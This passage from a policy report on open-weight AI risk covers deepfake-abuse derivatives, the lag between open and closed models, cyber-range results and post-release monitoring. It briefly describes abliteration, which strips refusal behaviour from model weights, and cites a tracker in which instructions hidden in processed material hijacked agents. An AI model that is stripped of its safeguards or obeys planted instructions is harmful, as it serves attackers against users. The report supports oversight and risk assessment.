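| Society: children's reports of faked sexual images | 420 in six months, after 397 in a year | Twice the previous year's rate | Funding for police, analysts and victim support; an inquiry into which tools people used |

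Testers check separately whether the model can copy a person's likeness and whether it can produce nudity, since a model that can do both can probably combine them. This way, no one has to make a sexual image of the volunteer. The threshold should be far lower for sexual images of children. These have no legitimate use to weigh against the harm, so a developer should hold back any model that readily produces them.

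Flux is well above the threshold for derivatives, and children's reports are at about 2.1 times the 2025 rate. But a 10% threshold proves nothing when the person setting it already knows that the readings were 7% and 29%. It would constrain officials only when they assessed the next model.

Only capability can be measured before release. The share of derivatives can be measured only afterward, when it can still inform decisions about the next model. People were already using Stable Diffusion to make pictures of real people well before the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, so a count of the Stable Diffusion derivatives made for this purpose could have served as a warning.

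Hosting sites can do a lot to keep out harmful models when they try. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. The researchers found no derivative there designed for realistic pictures of children, although people may share such files privately. Civitai's policy on adults was looser and allowed a derivative of a real person as long as the sample pictures beside it were not explicit. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the subject's consent, but almost 200 such derivatives were still on the site in December 2024.

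Bans on individual uploaders could help too. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" derivatives to Civitai, 1,397 had uploaded only one, and the other 1,407 had uploaded 96% of the files. Some banned uploaders would open new accounts, but bans could still make their work much more tedious. Cutting off payment would probably achieve less, since all the tips for these files came to only about $1,500.

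#### What the law allows

UK law already supports several of these responses. Free Press Journal reports that AI-generated child sexual abuse material is illegal, and that it is also illegal to adapt a model to produce it or to distribute such a model. Developing a model for this purpose carries up to five years in prison. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

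Strict laws of this kind can also obstruct testing, because testers may break them if the model they are checking produces abuse images of children. In November 2025 the UK government moved to make these checks legal for authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations. A body that kept the catalogue would need the same authorisation or have to rely on someone who had it.

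An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. The ban is easier to enforce against an app built to undress people in photographs than against a general image model that someone else later fine-tunes. The UK offences and the EU ban both give hosting sites a strong reason to stop supplying such models, but neither will remove copies from private machines.

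### Why the evidence of marginal risk is stronger here

For most entries, it is hard to show that open weights add any risk. Nobody can tell from a phishing email, for example, whether its author used an open model, a closed one or none. Here, the evidence shows part of the link, because most of the derivatives that Hawkins and colleagues counted are small add-on files that can't run without the weights of a particular open model.

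The Flux release also provides a rough before-and-after comparison. Uploads of "Celebrity" derivatives jumped in the month Flux came out, and by December 2024 people were adding almost 2,400 a month. That month, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. This is relevant to the hardest of NTIA's conditions, that new releases must add risk beyond that from models already in circulation. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, yet uploads still rose when a better model appeared.

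The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning tools were improving at the same time, and some people may simply have remade their old derivatives for the new model. The researchers counted files and did not measure whether more women became victims after August 2024. Even so, the evidence compares well with that for the rest of the catalogue. Would-be bioterrorists leave no public evidence, whereas these attackers advertise their tools openly, their victims can recognise themselves, and the study by Thiel and colleagues had already linked abuse material to open models.

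IWF's published totals count the images analysts found but do not break them down by the model that produced them, so they are not enough evidence to attribute the whole reported rise to open-weight models.

### Three harder cases

#### Political persuasion

In July 2024 NTIA noted that little research existed on how people react to false information when it comes from a chatbot instead of a social media post. Experiments have since answered part of this question. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions in the prompt up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less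 accurate.

The finding about training matters most for open weights. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far larger closed one. A test of the model as Meta released it would have missed this. Later work suggests the stakes are rising. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If further training still closes the gap between open and closed models, a campaign could run a similarly persuasive model on its own machines, where no company would see it.

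The catalogue still needs an indicator of reach, which would estimate how many people hold long political conversations with chatbots whose operators favour a side, and how many of those chatbots run on open-weight models. Experiments can't supply this estimate because their participants have agreed to hold a conversation that most voters would leave. A regulator could collect some of this information by requiring campaigns to declare the systems they use, though a foreign government would not comply.

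#### Emotional dependence on companions

A companion system is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend or partner. Weidinger and colleagues list the risk that such a system uses a person's trust to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. They also cite a hypothesis that heavy use of technology may increase isolation between sessions, an effect that a short laboratory test would miss.

Some of the best evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT with randomly assigned voices and topics. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

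ChatGPT is a hosted service, and the marginal risk of open weights could be positive or negative. Someone who runs an AI companion at home can leave out the age checks and the reminders to take a break, and no company will notice if they talk about suicide. But no company can change the companion's personality overnight or shut it down, either of which some users might experience as a bereavement.

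Download counts don't measure how many AI companions people run at home, because one person may use a model to write software while another uses the same model as a simulated girlfriend. The indicator would have to come from a panel survey that asked the same people every few months which companion they used, for how long, and how often they saw friends. The survey should recruit people before they start using companions, because otherwise researchers could not tell who was already lonely.

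#### Correlated failure

When many products rest on one base model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 5% of the customers who could repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject about 1 such customer in 8,000. If they use derivatives of one model and make identical mistakes, all three reject 1 in 20. Each bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, so testing any one bank would not reveal the difference.

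Weidinger and colleagues mention "algorithmic monocultures" as an effect that emerges only at the level of a whole system. A shared flaw in an open-weight model may also persist after a fix is released, because some users never install the fix. A company that hosts a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, but a faulty update would also affect every customer at once, possibly including several competing banks. Openness might reduce the risk of shared failures if many developers tune the model in different ways and their errors become less alike. Tse and colleagues warn of shared flaws in open base models and describe a mechanism, but they do not measure the size of its effect.

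Data is missing on what share of products in a given industry use each base model, and on how often those products fail on the same cases. The number of suppliers is a poor substitute. NTIA warns that open models may give the impression of more competition than exists, and ten lending tools sold under different brand names could all be built on the same weights. A financial regulator could ask lenders which base model they use, then send each of them the same invented loan applications and compare the rejections.

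### Disputes over social entries

#### Can anyone attribute a harm to open weights?

Sceptics can point to harms from hosted systems. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (January 2026) reported that the social network X was restricting its chatbot, Grok, after users had it sexualise pictures of women and children. If hosted products can be used this way, a rise in fake images is weak evidence against open models, and restricting those models might only move the abuse elsewhere. NTIA also reports that a closed model produced the deepfake of President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary in January 2024.

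Supporters of restrictions can reply that the Grok episode shows how hosted models differ from open ones. X could change the product within days, and the regulator Ofcom had a company to investigate. No equivalent step exists when someone abuses a downloaded model. Supporters can also argue that criminals have good reason to run a model privately if they can, which makes abuse of open models harder to catch.

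Both arguments are sound but incomplete, and better records would narrow the disagreement. Police who seize a computer can often see which model is on it. If investigators traced 30 of 100 cases to open models and 20 to hosted services, and could not trace the other 50, the entry could list the share involving open models as 30% to 80%. That range is too wide to be much use for deciding on a restriction, but it would show officials that they should fund tracing next.

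#### Who sets a threshold that rests on values?

Weidinger and colleagues write that "evaluation is never neutral", because someone has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. These decisions are hardest when reducing a harm could also limit something people value, as with a generator that makes both fakes of politicians and satire.

The case for letting experts set thresholds is that they understand the measurements, can act faster than a legislature and are less likely to move a threshold after a scandal. The case for elected officials is that expertise about image models can't settle how much satire is worth giving up to prevent a given number of fakes, and that people who lose out from the decision should be able to vote out whoever made it.

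Henrys (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*, reports a poll in which 78% of UK adults wanted companies to be required to test for harms before releasing their products. This shows strong support for testing, but polls like this one don't establish what test result should stop a release.

It seems best for experts to propose indicators and explain what each possible threshold would catch and what drawbacks it would have. Elected officials, or people answerable to them, would then choose the threshold and publish their reasons. Legislators have already made the main choice for images of child abuse by making them illegal, which is one reason this threshold is easier to set than the others.

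#### How should affected groups take part?

People who have suffered a harm often know things that testers don't. A developer might define a sexual image by nudity, whereas a woman who always covers her hair might be badly harmed by a fake that shows her fully dressed but bareheaded. If women like her have no say in the definition, the developer won't count harms like hers, and officials will read the low number as good news.

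The objection to relying on such groups is that those who come forward may not be typical. Well-organised campaigns can send someone to every meeting, but a 14-year-old whose classmates have made fakes of her probably won't go to any. Asking victims to describe their experience again for each revision also burdens them, and some would find it distressing.

Affected groups can contribute without attending meetings. Report Remove collects information from children while helping them, so they don't have to do anything extra for the catalogue. Open weights also let groups do their own testing. NTIA notes that civil rights organisations have a long history of testing for discrimination together and can continue this work on models they can download. A disability charity could test an open model for bias against its members without the developer's permission. The charity would still need someone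 with technical skill, and a catalogue's budget could reasonably pay for this person.

#### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

Those who worry about present harms can point to NTIA's own report, whose one worked template is about weapons. The report's size rule also left out every open image generator then available, even though the report described people already using them to abuse women and teenagers. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so a year spent on a biological test that may never matter takes time away from a harm with thousands of victims. Tests of dangerous knowledge also suit laboratories better than studies of schools or lenders do, because the tests need only a model and some experts.

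The opposite worry, that present harms will crowd out rare catastrophic ones, is at least as plausible. Present harms produce complaints, court cases and news stories, and a minister who ignores them soon faces political consequences. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to lobby for its prevention. Police forces, equality regulators and child-protection charities were working on abuse and discrimination long before language models existed, whereas the catalogue may be the only place where anyone is monitoring some catastrophic risks. If entries were ranked by the number of victims so far, the rare ones would always come last.

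Entries on rare harms and entries on social harms mostly need different experts, such as virologists to judge laboratory protocols and sociologists to survey lonely teenagers. They therefore compete little for staff, but they do compete for money and for officials' attention. The catalogue's keeper could reserve a minimum share of the budget for each kind and publish what it spent, so that people who disagree about the split can refer to the same figures.

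## Monitoring the capability lag and the use of released models

A risk case is only useful if someone monitors the measurements it calls for. The earliest evidence about open-weight models usually comes from closed ones, because open-weight developers tend to reach the same capabilities some months later. NTIA calls this delay, the capability lag, the policymaking runway. Once the weights are public, officials can also count downloads, modified copies and reports of misuse, but by then nobody can withdraw the model.

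### How to compute the lag

The calculation starts from D, the day a developer publishes a model's weights, and S, the model's score on some set of tests. T is the earliest day on which any closed model scored at least S. The lag is D − T, as yaroslavvb (2026) writes it in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the independent researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports that its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a measurement taken at release gives the lowest value in the cycle.

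Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, rather than the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. A catalogue that compares this year's lag with last year's also needs a fixed scale.

The lag in months can be a poor guide to the gap in capability. yaroslavvb notes that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60. Months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version of the index. When closed models improve suddenly, open-weight models can be three months behind and still far weaker, so a catalogue should record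 both the lag and the capability gap.

### The readings for 2026

Like NTIA, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

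CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). Fitting this formula to all the results puts every model on one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were therefore about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time.

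Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, and with one from February 2026 on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested both models, but only on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

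| Source of the reading | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own benchmarks | 2 months or less, for coding | About 2 months |
| Intelligence Index, from yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | – |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | 4 months | 5 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, from CAISI | 4 months | – |
| All five or four subjects, from CAISI | 6 months | 8 months |
| Long simulated attacks, from AISI | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

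Other researchers average over many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length, in human working hours, of the tasks they can complete half the time.

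### Why they differ

Excluding the developer's own figure, the table has five readings for the same release, GLM-5.2, and the longest is about twice the shortest. Most of the spread comes from choices the testers made.

Public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than private ones do. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems, ahead of the 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model two months older. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, intentionally or not. The analysis *how far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks in its own report, whereas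 CAISI committed to its list before it saw any results. Private tests are still better for measuring the gap, although outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and the model gets five attempts. Its long tests, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the ranges. AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may only be bad at following a long plan. The short-task figure fits a risk case about a skilled criminal who wants help with one step, while the range figure fits one about a beginner who wants the model to do everything.

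The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI refits its index many times on resampled data and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. This generous rule gives a lag of four months, while requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's gives six. The generous rule is safer for early warning, because officials lose more by learning too late that an open-weight model has caught up than by preparing too soon.

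Testers must also choose which closed model to count from. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Counting from GPT-5, which Kimi narrowly outscores, gives a lag of more than eight months. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which narrowly outscores Kimi, gives five months. Both counts are reasonable. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses the first method, while the formula D − T uses the second.

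CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of closed models with open ones. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and Amazon publishes weights. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo model was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December 2026, almost three times the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A reader who tracked only American open-weight models would therefore have overestimated the lag.

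Finally, a careless set-up can make an open-weight model look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Outside hosting companies sometimes run a model badly, and *how far behind are open models* cites this as a reason some private tests may exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them, as an attacker might.

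#### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI found an average lag slightly longer than the three months it had measured for January 2023 to October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch published a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range.

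Extrapolation doesn't settle whether the lag will shrink or grow. By Mozilla's fit, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling. If both trends continued, open-weight models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month and catch up in under 11 months. Few people expect that, and Tom's Hardware reports a prediction that the lag for Chinese models could instead grow to nine months. US officials have tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and American developers have made distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder.

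A handful of releases a year is too few to determine which forecast is right. Catalogue maintainers can use four to eight months as a working range for the lag for now, and should measure it again after every major release.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had offered it as a hosted service since 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on the 23rd, four days before that date. A catalogue needs models to be tested before their weights are public, but four days is too short to do much with the results.

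One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

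The other test was The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

One success in ten is weak evidence about the underlying rate, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The strongest closed models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The range had no defenders, however, and a real company might notice the first few failures. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given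 it a way in.

The testers called the results preliminary and did not estimate a lag from them, but an earlier score suggests a rough lower limit of nearly three months. GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3, released nearly three months later, had not caught up with it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first report and 24.4% in the second, so the scoring seems to have changed slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison.

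Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but The Decoder suggests that its training might make it worse at hacking. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on outputs from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of this skill. If that explanation is right, filters on closed models also lengthen the lag in dangerous subjects. But filters can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by a wide margin on PortBench too, and nobody filters requests to translate a program. Several leading Chinese developers also deny that they owe their progress to distillation. A catalogue therefore can't substitute a general index for measuring the lag in the subject of each risk case.

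### Tests that suggest a smaller gap

A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools, published a test on 23 November 2026 in which open-weight models did at least as well as closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and ran seven models three times each inside its own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

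This is weaker evidence of parity than it sounds. With 14 flaws, the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic, whose models were among the strongest. The company's software split the work among four agents and gave each model a list of 100 leads, so the models did not have to find their own way through a network, the task on which AISI saw the larger lag. When good software does part of the work and the targets are fairly easy, all the models get similarly high scores. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its software works with cheap models.

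Still, many real targets are fairly easy. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, although these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. The test suggests that for some crimes the lag has already ended and the open-weight model is cheaper.

An open-weight model can trail the frontier by half a year and still be good enough to do serious damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), an Epoch report from October, describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. On Epoch's index, that model was six to seven months behind the frontier. A risk case therefore needs an absolute capability threshold, and the lag only helps to predict when open-weight models will cross it.

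### What the lag leaves out

The lag for a capability can be measured only once open-weight models have reached it. Until then, the lag is known only to be at least the time since a closed model first showed the capability. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model always failed. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

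OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the lag for this capability starts on that date. If no open-weight model had matched it by the day of the announcement, the lag was already at least 89 days. An analyst who averages only completed lags will leave out the slow ones and underestimate the lag. AISI also warns that its estimate of four to seven months cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

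The calculation also counts the lag from the closed model's release, although the developer may have had the model for months by then. Evaluators who can test a model before its release therefore get a longer warning than the published lags imply.

Someone who has the weights may still be unable to run them. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for it has at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. So a case about a well-funded criminal gang could use a lag of four to eight months, and a case about a teenager with a gaming computer could use up to a year. A year would be too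 long an estimate if the teenager rented a server, but the company providing it might notice.

### Does the warning come in time?

Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold in some risk case at the start of January. Open-weight models follow four to eight months later, between May and September. If the planned response takes nine months to prepare, perhaps because hospitals have to replace old computers, it is ready in October, one to five months too late.

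That assumes officials know about the crossing on the first day. AISI announced the Zero Energy result almost three months after the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began, although it may have told other officials sooner. If testing and reporting take *m* months, the response takes *r* months, and the lag is *L* months, then the response is *m* + *r* − *L* months late.

| Capability lag | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 9 months | Response takes 9 months after 3 months of testing |
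|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month early | 5 months late | 8 months late |
| 6 months | 3 months early | 3 months late | 6 months late |
| 8 months | 5 months early | 1 month late | 4 months late |

Officials should plan for the short end of the range, because if they plan for the average, they will be late about half the time. Even four months may be too long, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on general capability.

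When a response is too slow, its trigger has to be set at a capability level below the real threshold. CAISI's scale gives a rough idea of how far below. GPT-5 scored about 800 points, if DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is a fair guide, and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 eight and a half months later, so the closed frontier rose by about 54 points a month. A trigger that comes five months earlier therefore has to be about 270 points below the threshold, where a model's odds of solving a task are about a fifth as high. If the threshold is a model that solves half of some set of dangerous tasks, the trigger should be a model that solves about 17% of them.

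The calculation assumes steady progress, but progress is uneven. A closed model could go from 10% to 60% in one release and jump past the trigger. A low trigger will also prompt some preparations that turn out to be unnecessary. That is tolerable for cheap steps, such as asking hospitals to list their old computers, but harder to justify for expensive ones.

### Counting downloads and traffic

After a model's weights are released, the focus of monitoring shifts from what the model can do to how people use it. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has compiled current practices and challenges in monitoring deployed AI in AI 800-4. Most of this monitoring requires records that only a system's operator has. An open-weight model can have thousands of operators, and Casper and colleagues list monitoring the whole ecosystem as an open technical problem.

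Downloads are the easiest thing to count. In December 2025, CAISI used them to judge the adoption of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. A month after its release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Comparing models at the same age makes sense because an older model has had more time to be downloaded.

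Absolute download counts mean less, because a company may download a model once and copy it to 1,000 machines, while an automated system may fetch the same file every night. The counts also miss copies shared over BitTorrent or on other sites. Downloads are still a fair first sign of how far a model has spread when the concern is a social harm such as biased lending, but they are almost useless for a rare attack, since the attacker needs only one copy.

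Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and this use is partly visible. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, publishes how much text each model processes. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten busiest models there in August 2026 had open weights. Closed models took 96% of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025. These figures cover different periods, and the first is based on volume while the second is based on revenue. Open-weight models are cheap, so customers can run a lot of text through them while spending little. Volume is the better indicator of exposure to a harm.

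A hosting company can also look for abuse and block the customers responsible, much as the developer of a closed model can. Few people own 64 specialised chips, so much of the serious use of the biggest models probably passes through these companies. The keeper of a catalogue could ask a dozen of them to report regularly how many customers they ban and why. Some hosts promise customers not to record prompts, so they would have little to report.

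Popularity matters more when a model has a known weakness. The security company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker that tests how models behave as agents, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material the model had to process. They hijacked Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Open-weight models did worse in general, but they vary. For example, none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. Gray Swan developed new benchmarks with Nvidia and says it pays for its public evaluations itself. A catalogue could multiply a model's failure rate by its traffic to decide which weakness to deal with first, though the result would apply only to unmodified copies.

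### Counting modified copies

Hosting sites let uploaders state which model they started from, so anyone can count a model's declared derivatives. For image generators, such counts have already shown how many derivatives depict real people. For language models, the most relevant derivatives are copies with their safeguards removed. One way to make them is abliteration, which involves finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and deleting it from the weights. Uploaders often put "abliterated" or "uncensored" in the name to attract users, which makes these copies easy to search for.

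A count of such names can be too high, because one uncensored model may appear in 20 compressed versions from different uploaders, or too low, because a careful criminal will upload nothing. It also measures only the supply of these models, not the demand for them. Many people want an uncensored model for fiction, or because the original refuses harmless questions.

For some risks, a low count of copies stripped of their safeguards is no reassurance, because the original model already helps and nobody needs to strip it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and the model never refused, though it did refuse most requests with an openly malicious purpose. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but usually complied if the testers asked again.

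Two other measurements would be more useful than the total. One is the number of days between a model's release and the first working copy stripped of safeguards, which shows how long the developer's protections lasted. The other is how much capability that copy keeps. CAISI did not test any stripped copies of GLM-5.2, so its results are a lower limit on what someone could get from the model. A testing body could download the most popular stripped copy of each major model and rerun the dangerous-capability tests within a few weeks.

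### Provenance marks

A provenance mark shows where something came from. One kind is a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer can build into a model's output and that software can detect but readers don't notice. If investigators found the mark in a wave of fraudulent messages, they could tell which model had produced them, which would give them the link between harm and model that most catalogue entries lack.

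Watermarks can help track the use of open-weight models only if users leave them in place, and people making abuse images with Stable Diffusion have disabled its watermark. The share of AI-generated material that carries a watermark therefore reflects how many users are careless enough to leave it on. A fall in that share could mean that misuse has declined or that more criminals are disabling the watermark.

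Investigators can also compare models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative tends to resemble its parent even if the uploader has renamed it. This would help to find undeclared derivatives on a hosting site, or to identify a model on a computer that police have seized. The comparison requires the model file, so it can't be done when investigators have only the model's output, such as a message sent to a fraud victim.

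### Incident reports and misuse on hosted services

Incident reports probably undercount harms from open-weight models, but researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing. In an invented example, police record 60 cases of a new kind of AI-assisted blackmail in a year and a victims' charity records 50, with ten cases on both lists. The police therefore recorded a fifth of the charity's cases. If they also recorded a fifth of all cases, the true total is 60 × 5, or 300, although the two lists together contain only 100.

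Biologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. If the charity encourages victims to go to the police, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If some victims would never tell anyone, they are missing from both lists and from the estimate. The method also needs enough cases to produce an overlap, which rules it out for rare harms.

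Reports from hosted services fill part of the gap. A company that runs a closed model can see what criminals ask for, how often, and which requests become more common. Open-weight models reach the same capabilities a few months later, so misuse on hosted services is a leading indicator of open-weight misuse. If criminals try a scheme on a closed model in January, they may well try it on an open-weight one by the summer.

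Abuse figures from hosted services are an unreliable guide to how much people misuse released models. People who run a model at home to avoid detection are likely to be more careful, and possibly more dangerous, than those who type a criminal request into a company's website. A fall in the figures can also be misleading. If a company bans 1,000 fraudsters and its abuse figures fall, some of them may have stopped and others may have downloaded a model. If victims' reports rose at the same time, that would suggest the fraudsters had moved to downloaded models.

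### Private use

These counts leave out anyone who downloads a model, runs it at home and tells nobody. Surveys can recover some of this use when the behaviour is common. In randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A single "yes" could come from the coin, so people have less reason to lie. If 60% answer "yes", 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of people do it.

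A survey of 1,400 people, about as many as Mozilla surveyed for its report, has a margin of error of around five percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether 20% of teenagers have used a private AI companion, or whether the share has doubled in two years. But a survey, even a larger one, is useless for measuring a crime that one person in a million would commit.

For harms of that kind, monitoring after release will probably find nothing until the attack. The seller of a controlled material might report a suspicious order, but the report would be the same whether or not the buyer had used the model. Testing before release is the last measurement that can affect whether the weights become public.

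## From a crossed threshold to a release decision

When a test shows that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold, someone, usually at the developer, has to decide whether to publish the weights anyway, hold them back for a time or keep them closed for good. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers make this decision on their own judgement, without a shared standard. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 is an attempt at such a standard.

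### Why open-weight models get lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues assess a release on four dimensions:

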